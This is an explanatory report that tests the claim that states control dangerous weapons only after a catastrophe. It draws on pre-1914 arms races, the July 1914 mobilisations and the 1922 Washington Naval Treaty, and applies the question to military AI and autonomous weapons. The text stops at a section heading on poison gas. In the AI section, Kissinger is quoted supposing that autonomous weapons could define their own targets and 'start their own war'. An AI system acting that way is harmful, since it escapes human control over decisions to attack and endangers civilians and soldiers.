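# Must a great war come before states control dangerous new weapons? World War I, arms control and military AI

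## The claim and how history can test it

Before 1914 the great powers of Europe spent decades enlarging their armies and navies against one another. They also agreed to some limits on weapons, including an 1899 ban on shells that spread poison gas. World War I nevertheless killed millions of people and made gas, submarines and bombing aircraft ordinary parts of war. Governments then resumed negotiations. In 1922 they signed a treaty limiting warships, and in 1925 they signed the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical weapons.

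Many people conclude from this sequence that states will not effectively control a dangerous new weapon until it has caused harm on the scale of a major war. This catastrophe-first claim has become a common argument about artificial intelligence, especially about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision. Observers still attribute few deaths to such weapons. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) lists at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024 and three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

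Whether the claim is true affects what governments and campaigners should do now. *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late* (News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged states to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons at once, arguing that safeguards become harder to establish the longer they wait. Campaigners had made the same case a few days earlier in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). If a catastrophe has to come first, these appeals are too early to succeed, and campaigners would do better to draft rules for states to adopt afterward. Otherwise, governments that wait for a disaster are giving up a real chance to control the weapons before one happens.

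In this report, arms control means any agreed or tacit limit on developing, making, owning, deploying or using a weapon, so it covers much more than treaties. A norm is a shared expectation about what states may do, whether or not it is law. Verification is how states check that others keep an agreement, for example by sending inspectors to count stockpiles. In an arms race, rivals increase their forces in response to each other.

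### Three versions of the claim

People who say that catastrophe comes first may mean any of three things. They may mean that catastrophe is necessary, so that no weapon comes under lasting control unless it has first done enormous harm. They may mean only that catastrophe makes control more likely. Or they may mean that catastrophe is sufficient, so that control will follow once the harm has happened. These claims are easy to confuse, but different cases would refute each of them.

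| | Lasting control | No lasting control |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Fits all three versions | Refutes "sufficient"; counts against "likelier" |
| No catastrophe | Refutes "necessary"; counts against "likelier" | Fits all three versions |

One solid case in the lower left would disprove the necessary version, and one in the upper right would disprove the sufficient version. No single case can disprove the "likelier" version. Testing it means comparing the share of weapons that came under control among those that caused a catastrophe with the share among those that did not. History offers perhaps a dozen usable cases, so any answer will be rough.

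Another problem is that someone who believes a great war is sufficient for states to control a weapon can answer any failure by saying that control will take another few decades. German forces first used gas on a large scale at Ypres in 1915, and states agreed to ban the possession of chemical weapons in 1993, 78 years later. When the delay is long enough, other causes deserve the credit.

Military value, meaning how much a state's own leaders and forces think a weapon helps them win, can also mislead us. If a weapon causes horror but proves to be of little use and is then banned, the generals' indifference may explain the ban just as well as the public's horror does. The case still falls in the upper left of the table, where it seems to support the claim.

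The hardest problem in testing the claim is that people may fear a new weapon because of an earlier catastrophe with a different one. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, argue that governance often emerges in response to *perceived* extreme risk, and they give the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as one example. They draw on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who held in 1979 that the anticipation of danger was humanity's only reliable guide in a technological age. If fear of a weapon can lead states to control it before it does harm, the necessary version of the claim is false as it stands. Its defenders can reply that some earlier catastrophe, with some other weapon, taught people to be afraid. That may be true, but every weapon invented since 1918 has appeared when people already remembered a world war, so this reply makes the claim nearly impossible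 to test. The version worth testing is that a weapon must itself cause harm before states control it.

### What counts as control

The phrase "learning to govern" a weapon covers four steps, and states can complete some of them without the others:

1. They agree a text.
2. They obey it in war.
3. They verify it.
4. It lasts.

Lena Trabucco, who works on military law at the University of Copenhagen, shows why the first step is not enough in a 2025 essay for the Hoover Institution. In 1899 states prohibited expanding bullets, which spread out on impact and cause terrible wounds. Many colonial powers then argued that the prohibition applied only to wars among European nations. Trabucco concludes that controlling a new weapon requires credible verification and a written rule that applies in every kind of war. States went further in controlling chemical weapons. The 1925 Protocol banned their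 use but not their stockpiling, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention banned production, possession and transfer and gave an international body intrusive powers of inspection.

Compliance with weapons rules in war is harder to judge than it looks, because a rule can be partly obeyed. The writer Peter W. Singer has suggested that peacetime scruples about weapons give way once a country is fighting for its life. *Is arms control over emerging technologies just a peacetime luxury?*, a 2019 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, offers a historical reply. Its best example is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned certain incendiary munitions. In 1914 these munitions proved very good at destroying the balloons that directed artillery fire. German pilots received written orders to fire them only at balloons. British and French pilots asked for similar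 written orders because they feared summary execution if the enemy captured them with such ammunition. Military need weakened the ban, but the ban still limited what pilots did.

Verification depends heavily on what the weapon is made of. Inspectors can count and destroy chemical stockpiles, but Trabucco points out that algorithms leave few physical traces. A limit can reasonably be counted as lasting if it outlives the governments that agreed to it and survives at least one serious temptation to break it.

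A weapon belongs in the left-hand column of the table when states obey a limit on it in war and the limit lasts. States usually achieve this through written agreements and inspections, but some limits are tacit, and some written bans have no inspectors.

### What counts as catastrophe

"Harm on the scale of a major war" has no agreed threshold, and writers who use the idea have very different events in mind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell reports in Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* that the head of one AI company expects no government control before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", a reference to the 1986 Soviet reactor accident. Russell also told NDTV that this executive regarded such a disaster as the best case, since it would at least get governments to regulate. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, uses the destruction of a city as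 the measure. Others mean a world war. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) sets an even lower bar by dating nuclear cooperation to the years after a run of security incidents and near misses, none of which became a catastrophe.

The answer also depends on whether we count the harm done by the weapon or by the whole war. Gas killed roughly 90,000 people in a war that killed millions, so it would not count as a catastrophe if the weapon itself had to kill millions. Some weapons harm a few people at a time, over decades and many small wars.

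The result depends partly on the threshold for a catastrophe. If it is high, few weapons count as catastrophic, so more of the controlled ones fall in the lower left of the table and the necessary version looks weak. A low threshold puts more of the uncontrolled ones in the upper right, which weakens the sufficient version. Moving the threshold from case to case can rescue either version. A workable threshold, fixed in advance, is that a weapon has killed tens of thousands of people within a major war. Gas and the atomic bomb meet it, an accident like Chernobyl does not, and weapons whose death tolls build up slowly are borderline. Autonomous weapons have not come close.

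### Kant's argument

The oldest clear statement of the idea is probably in Kant's *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), a series of numbered theses on where human history is heading. Kant says that people want company, but each also wants everything to go his own way. He calls this "unsocial sociability" and argues that the quarrels it produces are bad enough to drive individuals to live under a common law.

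In the Seventh Thesis, Kant applies the same reasoning to states, which relate to one another as lawless individuals once did. War, the endless build-up of arms and the hardship that states suffer even in peacetime push them at first into "inadequate and tentative attempts". Finally, after "devastations, revolutions, and even complete exhaustion", they enter a league of nations. He adds that they could have used reason to reach this step at the beginning, with far less sad experience.

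That aside shows that Kant does not think catastrophe is necessary in principle, since states could have reasoned their way into the league. He doesn't expect them to, though in the Eighth Thesis he allows that our intelligent action may bring the happy outcome sooner. He is closer to the sufficient version, because he thinks that enough suffering forces states to agree. But it may take any number of wars, so the failure of peace after one particular war would not count against his view.

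The guarantee also assumes that nature has a purpose for humankind and arranges events to achieve it, which few historians would now accept. Kant recognizes that if blind chance rules instead, discord may lead to "a hell of evils" and destroy civilization. Without the assumption, his Seventh Thesis is a conjecture about how states behave and has to be tested like any other.

Kant's argument differs from the modern claim in two ways. He wants a remedy for war in general rather than for a particular weapon. And when he lists what war does to human development, he puts more weight on the burden of constant readiness for war than on the devastation of war itself. This suggests that states could also come to restraint without a catastrophe, because they get tired of paying for that readiness.

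### The claim applied to AI

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, did much to popularise comparisons between AI and 1914, though he did not quite claim that catastrophe must come before control. In *The Push for Peace*, an essay for The Spectator in December 2022, he wrote that the nations of 1914 did not properly understand how technology had changed their armed forces. He warned that autonomous weapons can define and target their own threats and so could "start their own war". He also wrote that one reason talks had not begun was that serious negotiation might disclose new discoveries, which each side sees as a risk. But the essay's historical parallel is between Ukraine and 1916, when the warring powers missed a chance for a mediated peace.

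*Henry Kissinger says the U.S. and China…* (Bove, 2023) reports that, in a May 2023 interview with The Economist, Kissinger called US–China rivalry the "classic pre-World War I situation", in which neither side had much room for political concession and any disturbance could lead to catastrophe. He said that powers of this type had historically been bound to fight, but that "this is not a normal circumstance", because of AI and because each side's nuclear weapons could destroy the other. He was arguing that leaders should show restraint before a war. He and the political scientist Graham Allison later proposed arms control for AI in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, where they found it unsurprising that many people were looking to history for instruction.

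Bradley Alaniz, a US Navy officer, and Jed Macosko, a professor who studies the mechanics of cells, made the claim more directly in 2020. In Mind Matters' *What Can We Learn from History About Stopping AI Warfare?*, they wrote that, if the past is any guide, the world may suffer an AI catastrophe before it takes global steps to regulate the technology. Their precedent is the ban on chemical weapons after World War I. They still hope for a prohibition before any disaster. In their reading, states have mostly kept their agreements on weapons of mass destruction and have often ignored those on landmines and aerial weapons, so experts should first establish that malicious AI belongs in the mass-destruction class. Their template is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists agreed that organisms with modified DNA should not be released into the wild. Asilomar dealt with research rather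 than a weapon, so it does not belong in the table, but no genetic disaster came before it, which makes it a strange precedent for anyone who thinks that harm has to come first. Alaniz and Macosko actually hold the "likelier" version of the claim, and only tentatively.

Trabucco's essay is the most direct reply to the idea of waiting. She concludes that law must anticipate catastrophe, because if states wait for disaster, the law will lag behind the technology. She acknowledges that this is hard because states have no accepted definition of an autonomous weapon, militaries can use civilian algorithms with little change, rivals fear that restraint will leave them exposed, and nobody has a good way to inspect software. She adds that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

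Trabucco says what states *ought* to do, while the catastrophe-first claim is a prediction about what they *will* do, so both could be right. She even grants part of the prediction by listing waiting for a first AI catastrophe "to trigger political will" as one of the paths open to states. But she does disagree with the claim about timing. By her rule, if a weapon becomes central to military power before the disaster, the disaster may come too late to produce a ban. Türk's warning has the same structure.

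Garton Ash goes further. He cites a paper from the British think tank Chatham House which argues that global coordination on AI will take a major crisis. This is the version of the claim in which a catastrophe is necessary, and Garton Ash calls it too optimistic. He accepts that a catastrophe may be needed, but fears that even an AI Hiroshima would not bring humankind together sufficiently, because companies are competing for profit and the United States and China are competing for power.

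### Three comparisons under one name

"World War I" stands for at least three different comparisons in these arguments, and evidence for one of them often gets spent on another.

Some writers mean that arms races led to war. Historians dispute this claim about the causes of World War I. It is relevant to whether rivalry in AI is dangerous, but not to when states agree on rules. Someone could believe both that arms races cause wars and that states can ban a weapon before a war begins.

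Others mean that new weapons killed people before any rule against them held, and gas is the standard example. Alaniz and Macosko make this comparison, which is the only one of the three that directly supports the catastrophe-first claim.

A third group means that military timetables moved faster than diplomacy. Kissinger describes two alliances whose mobilisation schedules had linked their strategies, so that a murder in Sarajevo could grow into a general war. Even a perfectly kept ban on gas would not have slowed the mobilisations of 1914. The AI counterpart is a crisis in which machines act faster than leaders can confer. The useful remedies here are procedures that slow a crisis down and keep people in charge of the decision to attack.

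Some comparisons with 1914 do not involve weapons. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is 2026 the New 1914?* (2026), the Yale historian Odd Arne Westad likens the present to the years just before the war because several great powers now compete, globalisation is failing and nationalism is rising. If Westad is right, a great war is more likely than most people assume. But his comparison does not establish whether states could agree to control a weapon before such a war.

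## The arms races before 1914, the war, and the warship treaties after it

Europe had two arms races before World War I. Britain and Germany competed in battleships, most intensely between 1906 and 1912. Germany, Austria-Hungary, France and Russia competed in trained soldiers, mainly from 1910 onward. Governments tried to limit both build-ups and failed. In February 1922, a little over three years after the armistice, five naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of battleships and start almost no new ones for ten years. Of the agreements made after 1918, this one looks most like proof that states needed a great war before they would restrain themselves.

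### The naval race

Germany opened the race with two navy laws, in 1898 and 1900. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015) explains that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, head of the Imperial Naval Office, wanted the laws to give Germany two capital ships for every three British ones. Capital ships were the largest warships, meaning battleships and, later, the faster and more thinly armoured battle cruisers. A fleet of that size would have a real chance in a defensive battle in the North Sea, and Tirpitz expected this threat to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. British planners were slow to respond because until after 1906 they worried more about France and Russia.

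In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which displaced nearly 18,000 tons, carried ten 12-inch guns and reached 21 knots with steam turbines. The newest battleships of 1904 displaced about 12,000 tons, carried four 12-inch guns and reached 18 knots. The historian Eric Dorn Brose gives these figures in 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, and counts 39 British battleships built or building in 1904 against 24 German ones. The new ship made all of them obsolete. Britain lost the most because it had the most battleships, and Germany could now compete from a more even start. Germany's navy law of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and the law of 1908 raised that to four.

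The race was most frantic in early 1909. Germany's published timetable would give it no more than 13 dreadnoughts, as all ships of the new type were now called, by the spring of 1912. But the British Admiralty received reports that German yards were starting ships early. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows how the forecast rose to 17, or 21 at worst, when Britain expected to have 18. The public took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", the cabinet quarrelled for months, and several admirals threatened to resign. Winston Churchill, then one of the ministers trying to hold spending down, later joked that the Admiralty had demanded six ships, the economists had offered four, "and we finally compromised on eight" (International Churchill Society, 2017).

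Part of the intelligence was right. Tirpitz admitted to the German parliament in March 1909 that he had promised the contracts for two ships months ahead of schedule, which he said was to get a better price. But neither ship entered service early. German yards needed 36 to 40 months to complete a large vessel, partly because a single group of firms made nearly all the armour plate and rarely delivered on time. In April 1912 Germany had nine dreadnoughts in commission. British observers had been fairly good at noticing contracts, factory extensions and purchases of nickel, but they wrongly assumed the worst about what Germany would do with them.

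Britain won the race because it could pay for it. Between 1908 and 1912 it launched 29 capital ships to Germany's 17, according to the naval historian John Maurer. Its naval budget rose by more than 40 percent, while Germany's nearly doubled. The Liberal government raised the money through the "People's Budget" of 1909. Churchill told the House of Commons in March 1912 that without that budget, the fleet's growth would have required more taxes or borrowing (Hansard, *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*). The German national government had no tax on income or wealth until 1913 and borrowed the money for half of its dreadnoughts. Bönker counts 45 British dreadnoughts and battle cruisers finished or under construction when war came, against 26 German. History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War* counts only completed dreadnoughts and gets 20 to 13.

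In the winter of 1911–12, Germany's leaders moved their spending priority from the navy to the army, and shipbuilding budgets fell by 15 percent after 1911. Tirpitz still struggled to admit that he had lost the naval race.

### The land race

The competition in armies started later and moved faster. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, dates it from a Russian reorganisation in 1910. Defeat by Japan in 1905 had left Russia too weak to threaten anyone in Europe, and for several years Germany and Austria-Hungary were unusually safe. Good harvests then refilled the Russian treasury, and the army adopted a system that let it mobilise faster. Russia's planners wanted an army that could fight in any direction, and their plan for 1910 was defensive, but officers in Berlin and Vienna noticed mainly the faster mobilisation.

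Diplomatic crises did the rest. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco to put pressure on France and got little for it. Some Germans concluded that the navy was useless as a means of pressure, and an army law followed in 1912. The First Balkan War of 1912–13 strengthened Serbia on Austria-Hungary's southern border and prompted a second, much larger German law. France answered by lengthening military service from two years to three. Russia approved its "Great Programme" in July 1914, which was to raise its peacetime army by 45 percent, to nearly 1.9 million men, by 1917. Brose's figures show how sharp the increase was for the countries in the middle of Europe:

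| | Peacetime army, 1911 | Peacetime army, 1914 | Army spending, 1911 (£ million) | Army spending, 1913 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 613,000 | 811,000 | 46.9 | 78.3 |
| Austria-Hungary | 353,000 | 494,000 | 22.4 | 34.4 |
| France | 594,000 | 850,000 | 40.5 | 44.2 |
| Russia | 1,345,000 | 1,300,000 (1913) | 58.1 | 75.8 |

New weapons had little to do with this. Equipment probably took less than a quarter of continental army budgets, and aircraft and airships accounted for very little of the spending. Brose gives technology a bigger role, since armies were also buying machine guns and quick-firing artillery out of fear of falling behind. But the army laws mostly dealt with how many men the state called up, how long they served and how fast they could reach the frontier, so a ban on any particular weapon would barely have affected the land arms race.

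German generals feared where the arms race was heading more than the current balance of forces. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, told his government in 1914 that the army was in a relatively strong position. France had just filled its ranks with raw conscripts and was short of heavy artillery. By 1917 those conscripts would be trained reservists, Russia would have a larger army, and railways built with French help would carry Russian divisions to the front up to 30 percent faster. Germany could not easily respond because its parliament was unwilling to approve still more taxes. In early June, weeks before the assassination in Sarajevo, Moltke wished that things would "finally boil over".

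### Attempts at limits before the war

Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called the first Hague peace conference, in 1899, largely to discuss a halt in armaments. His reasons were practical, as Austria-Hungary was preparing to buy quick-firing field guns and Russia could not afford to match them. The Russian delegates proposed that states freeze the size of their armies and their military budgets for five years. Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, the German military delegate, replied that arms spending was not crushing the German people. He also objected that a freeze on troop numbers would leave Russia free to build railways to its western frontier. That objection looks stronger given what Russia did after 1910. The conference banned a few weapons, including gas shells, but on the size of armies and budgets it resolved only that lower spending was "extremely desirable".

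Britain and Germany came closer to a bargain, though never very close. In 1909 Germany offered to slow its shipbuilding if Britain first promised to stay neutral in any continental war. Britain wanted the slowdown first and would not promise neutrality at all, because it might then have to stand by while Germany defeated France and Russia. The British war minister, Richard Haldane, tried again in Berlin in February 1912 but did not reach an agreement. The prime minister, Herbert Asquith, said only a promise of neutrality would satisfy Germany, "a promise we cannot give".

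Churchill, who became head of the Admiralty in October 1911, then tried to limit shipbuilding without diplomacy or a signed agreement. In March 1912 he told Parliament that Britain would lay down two extra ships for every extra German one, but that if Germany dropped the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop five. He repeated the idea of a "naval holiday" a year later in a speech printed in Hansard's *Mr. Churchill's Statement*, when he was asking for £46.3 million. He argued that a warship's value depends almost entirely on the ships it may have to meet, so if everyone stopped building for twelve months, nobody would be weaker. In October 1913 he said that if Britain gave up four ships and Germany two, Britain would save £12 million over three years and Germany £6 million.

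Kaiser Wilhelm II replied that such an arrangement "would only be possible between allies". Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee in February 1914 that Germany would refuse even a formal offer. Many in Britain also disliked the idea, including the Conservative opposition and senior diplomats. Churchill hoped to discuss the naval holiday in person at the Kiel regatta that summer, along with limits on the size of ships and mutual inspection of shipyards. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, stopped him from going.

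Bönker dismisses the later talk of naval holidays as propaganda. Maurer thinks Churchill was sincere, and cites the German ambassador, who reported at the time that he was. Churchill's own letters fit both readings. He told his colleagues in May 1914 that he did not expect an agreement, and that a German refusal would help him defend his budget at home. Either way, the scheme would have preserved Britain's lead, which Tirpitz had spent his career trying to change.

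One pair of rivals, Argentina and Chile, stopped a naval race in these years without fighting. They had nearly gone to war over their border in the Andes, but in May 1902, with Britain mediating, they agreed to give up the warships they had on order and to acquire no more for five years. They sold four large ships then under construction to Britain and Japan. Their fleets were small, but the agreement contained the main elements of the one that the great powers signed twenty years later. Argentina and Chile settled their border dispute at the same time, which distinguished their agreement from the Anglo-German talks.

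### July 1914

European armies were much smaller in peacetime than in war. To mobilise, a government called up its reservists, who collected their equipment at depots and joined their units. Trains then carried the units to the frontier on timetables that staff officers had written long before. A country that finished first could attack while its enemy was still assembling, so every general staff wanted to start early.

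Germany had the tightest schedule because it expected to fight on two fronts. It planned to send most of its army west, defeat France in six weeks and then turn on Russia, which would need about that long to gather its forces. Once Russia began to mobilise, each day that passed left Germany less time to beat the French (Sass, 2014, *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*). The plan also required troops to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège almost at once, so the German army, unlike other armies, could not mobilise and then wait long at the border.

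After a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June, nearly four weeks passed without any great power moving its army. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July. From then on events went quickly:

- 24–25 July: Russia's ministers decided that four military districts should prepare to mobilise against Austria-Hungary, and the tsar approved the decision the next day, as the blog *June 28th 1914* (2014) recounts.
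- 26 July: Moltke drafted the note demanding that Belgium let German troops through. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, places this on the same day that Germany rejected a British offer of mediation.
- 28 July: Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.
- 29 July: The tsar signed two decrees, one for mobilisation against Austria-Hungary alone and one for general mobilisation. His generals had no plan for the first, according to Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War*. That evening he chose general mobilisation, then cancelled it after a telegram from the Kaiser.
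- 30 July: The tsar gave way to his advisers and ordered general mobilisation after all. France pulled its border troops back ten kilometres to show that it did not mean to attack, as Rickard (2007), in *30 July 1914*, records. In Berlin, Oxford University Press (2014) reports, Moltke began to panic. He urged Austria-Hungary to mobilise against Russia while the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was still urging it to accept mediation.
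- 31 July: Austria-Hungary ordered general mobilisation. Germany declared a "state of danger of war", the first step towards its own mobilisation, as Rickard (2007), in *31 July 1914*, notes, and gave Russia twelve hours to stop.
- 1 August: France and Germany ordered mobilisation within minutes of each other, and Germany declared war on Russia.
- 2–4 August: Germany delivered its demand to Belgium, declared war on France and invaded Belgium. Britain then declared war on Germany.

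Each government had its own reason to fear mobilising late. Russia's long distances made its army the slowest to assemble, and its generals believed that a partial mobilisation would disrupt the railways if they later needed a full one. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, told his ministers that each day's delay would cost about 15 to 20 kilometres of French territory. Austria-Hungary had to choose whether to send its reserve force against Serbia or Russia before it knew what Russia would do. All of these calculations rested on the badly mistaken belief, described in Van Evera's *Cult of the Offensive* (1984), that attackers would have the advantage and wars would be short.

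Politicians found out late how few choices the war plans left them. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser heard that Britain might stay neutral if Germany did not attack France, and he told Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke said that it could not be done. The staff had dropped its plan for a main deployment against Russia in 1913.

### Did the arms races cause the war?

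Grey thought the arms race had led to the war. Early in 1914 he had warned that excessive spending on armaments "must lead to a catastrophe", and in his memoirs he wrote that the fear spread by great armaments had "made war inevitable". The Concord Review's *World War One* (2024), which reprints the passage, notes that Grey was fond of explanations that played down human agency. Such explanations also played down his own responsibility, since he had run British foreign policy for more than eight years.

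Other accounts emphasise people and their decisions. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list several versions of the case against Germany. The mildest is that its leaders took a calculated risk of continental war to make gains, and lost control. In the harshest, which many readers know from the German historian Fritz Fischer, they wanted the war. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor instead blamed the military plans and called the result "war by timetable", a view that RealClearBooks' *Who Really Started the First World War?* (2011) summarises. Historians who blame miscalculation point out that each government expected another to back down.

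Any explanation must also account for why the war began in 1914. Levy and Mulligan (2021), in *Why 1914 but Not Before?*, observe that crises in 1905, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13 arose under similar conditions without leading to a great-power war. Causes that change slowly, such as nationalism or military culture, cannot account for the difference. This is a serious problem for Grey's explanation, because great armaments already existed during all of those earlier crises.

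Stevenson has a better version of the arms-race argument, in which the danger came from one side overtaking the other, whatever the total number of soldiers. In 1905 and 1909 France and Russia gave way because their armies were not ready. By 1914 they thought they could win, while Germany thought it could still win but would soon be unable to. Bethmann Hollweg admitted after the war that it had been in a way a preventive war, since the generals had told him that in two years they would no longer be able to avoid defeat. The historian Niall Ferguson goes further in an extract printed in Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, calling the belief that Germany could not win the arms race against its continental neighbours the decisive factor.

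There is good evidence against going as far as Ferguson does. Between 1887 and 1893 the same powers passed a similar series of army laws during similar crises, and German generals feared then too that their rivals would overtake them. Moltke's uncle, then chief of staff, recommended a preventive war against Russia in 1887. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck overruled him, and the race ended in a fairly stable balance with larger armies. Even in spring 1914 the German government was considering new railways and fortresses as alternatives to war. Stevenson concludes that the land race was a necessary condition for the war but far from a sufficient one. It is hard to establish from a single war that the race was necessary. The documents seem to give much better support to the claim that the race explains why German leaders preferred war in 1914 to war in 1917.

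The naval race matters less. Bönker says it did not cause the decision for war, though it left Britain and Germany hostile and suspicious of each other. Brose gives it a larger role in spreading the war. He argues that British ministers could not let the German navy drive the French fleet from the sea. They also seized two dreadnoughts that British yards had just completed for Turkey, which helped push the Turks to Germany's side.

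Military Strategy Magazine also objects to treating the races as a cause at all, because governments built up their forces deliberately, to deter or intimidate their rivals. On that view, the arms race was one way they conducted their quarrels. This is true of Tirpitz's fleet and of Russia's decision in late 1912 to keep an extra 350,000 conscripts with the army. But a build-up that starts as a bluff can still give a rival a reason to strike first.

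### Arms races and war in the statistics

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), the political scientist Michael Wallace tested whether arms races lead to war by examining 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. He measured how fast each side's military spending had been growing before the dispute, multiplied the two rates, and counted a high result as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82 percent) ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 percent). That is an unusually large gap for a study of this kind.

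Much of it came from the way Wallace counted. He treated each pair of countries separately, so the two world wars supplied many of his 26 wars. Because he multiplied the two countries' rates, a very fast build-up by one could count as a race even when the other was doing little. Paul Diehl recoded the data in 1983, merging pairs that belonged to the same dispute and requiring both sides to have raised spending by at least 8 percent a year for three years. Only 3 of the 12 disputes with a mutual build-up (25 percent) then ended in war, compared with about one in seven of the rest, and 10 of the 13 wars had no such build-up before them. With only 12 disputes in the first group, one more war would have raised its 25 percent to 33.

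Susan Sample re-examined both studies in 1997 and found that mutual build-ups did make war more likely, though much less so than Wallace had thought. Many of the disputes that seemed to break the pattern were followed within five years by a war between the same rivals, and others occurred in the nuclear age. In later work she found a clear link between build-ups and war among major powers before 1945 and none afterward. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) identified arms races among long-standing rivals without first looking for disputes, and found that rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars.

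Before nuclear weapons, arms races probably raised the risk of war between great powers, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. Part of the link must also come from governments arming because they expect a war. None of these studies can fully separate the two effects, but they do rule out Grey's claim that arming makes war "inevitable".

### The Washington treaty

The war ended the naval race between Britain and Germany and started another among three of the winners, the United States, Japan and Britain. German crews sank most of their own surrendered fleet at Scapa Flow, in Scotland, in 1919. By then the United States was carrying out a 1916 programme that included ten battleships and six battle cruisers. Japan had adopted a programme of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, and Britain ordered four very large battle cruisers in 1921.

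When the naval powers met in Washington that November, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened with a list of ships. He proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 capital ships, some afloat and some still under construction, with a total of nearly 1.9 million tons. The Washington Naval Treaty, which the three signed with France and Italy on 6 February 1922, changed some details and kept the substance. It set these ceilings on total tonnage:

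| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

This gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3. The parties also agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions, such as two for Britain. Before the war, Churchill had asked Germany for a pause of one year. Under the treaty, no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

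Cost was the strongest reason for the agreement. Britain's national debt had grown more than tenfold during the war, and Japan was spending about a third of its budget on the navy. The United States could have outbuilt both, but Congress was unwilling to pay for it, and the American public strongly favoured disarmament. War-weariness made it easier for all three governments to win support for the treaty at home.

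The treaty's design also helped. Only five states had to agree, and only three of them mattered much. A battleship took about three years to build in a yard that foreigners could often see, so nobody needed inspectors to count hulls. The 1909 scare had shown that governments could still misread what they counted, but a ban on new construction removed most of the guesswork because a single new keel would be a violation. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew that it would settle for 60. Japan accepted 60, and in exchange the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, which made Japan safer in its own waters than one would expect from the ratio.

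The limits worked where they applied, but the navies began competing in cruisers instead. The treaty restricted each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a country could have, so the navies built cruisers of exactly that size, or claimed to. Several Italian and Japanese cruisers were well over the limit, which was hard to detect because tonnage is much harder to judge from outside than the number of ships. The powers failed to agree on cruisers at Geneva in 1927 but succeeded in part with the London Naval Treaty of 1930. In it, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines and extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept the new limits.

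The London treaty caused a crisis in Japan. Naval officers accused the government of giving away the country's security, and a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who later died of his wounds. As the military gained power, the navy came to demand equality with the United States and Britain. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and it walked out of a new conference in January 1936. The limits on fleet size ended that December. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

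### How much of the treaty the war explains

The war contributed a great deal to the warship treaties. It removed Germany, whose quarrel with Britain had ruined every earlier attempt to limit warships, and the three leading naval powers that remained had no dispute as deep. Britain had outbuilt Germany in 1909, but the war left it too poor to outbuild a richer rival. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation in Washington, concluded from the war that modern war depended on money and industry, that Japan could borrow enough only from the United States, and that it therefore could not fight the United States.

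Horror at battleships contributed very little to the warship treaties. Jutland, the only full-scale battle between the British and German fleets, killed about 8,600 men in 1916, far fewer than the threshold of tens of thousands. British battleships did more harm indirectly, by keeping the German fleet in port while smaller ships enforced the blockade. The hunger that followed contributed to the deaths of hundreds of thousands of German civilians. Yet the negotiators in Washington, who were trying to avoid paying for another arms race, did not restrict blockades.

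Suffering in the war also did not decide who would accept limits. Japan accepted the lower ratio although it had lost fewer than 2,000 men, and the United States proposed the deepest cuts although its losses were small by European standards. Three years after the armistice, with the war still fresh in memory, Britain, Japan and the United States were still ordering battleships. They stopped when the bills became too large and their political disputes looked manageable. Argentina and Chile had ended their own naval race in similar circumstances in 1902.

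The treaty therefore gives some support to the "likelier" version of the catastrophe-first claim, because the war produced the debts and the change of rivals that made a bargain possible. It gives little support to the "necessary" version and least to the "sufficient" version. The limits outlived the governments that signed them and survived the dispute of 1930, but they depended on Japan continuing to believe that it could not win a race, and they lasted less than fifteen years. The treaty is also an awkward precedent for controlling new weapons, because battleships were old and familiar by 1922 and navies could still build the newer aircraft carriers.

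## Poison gas and germ weapons

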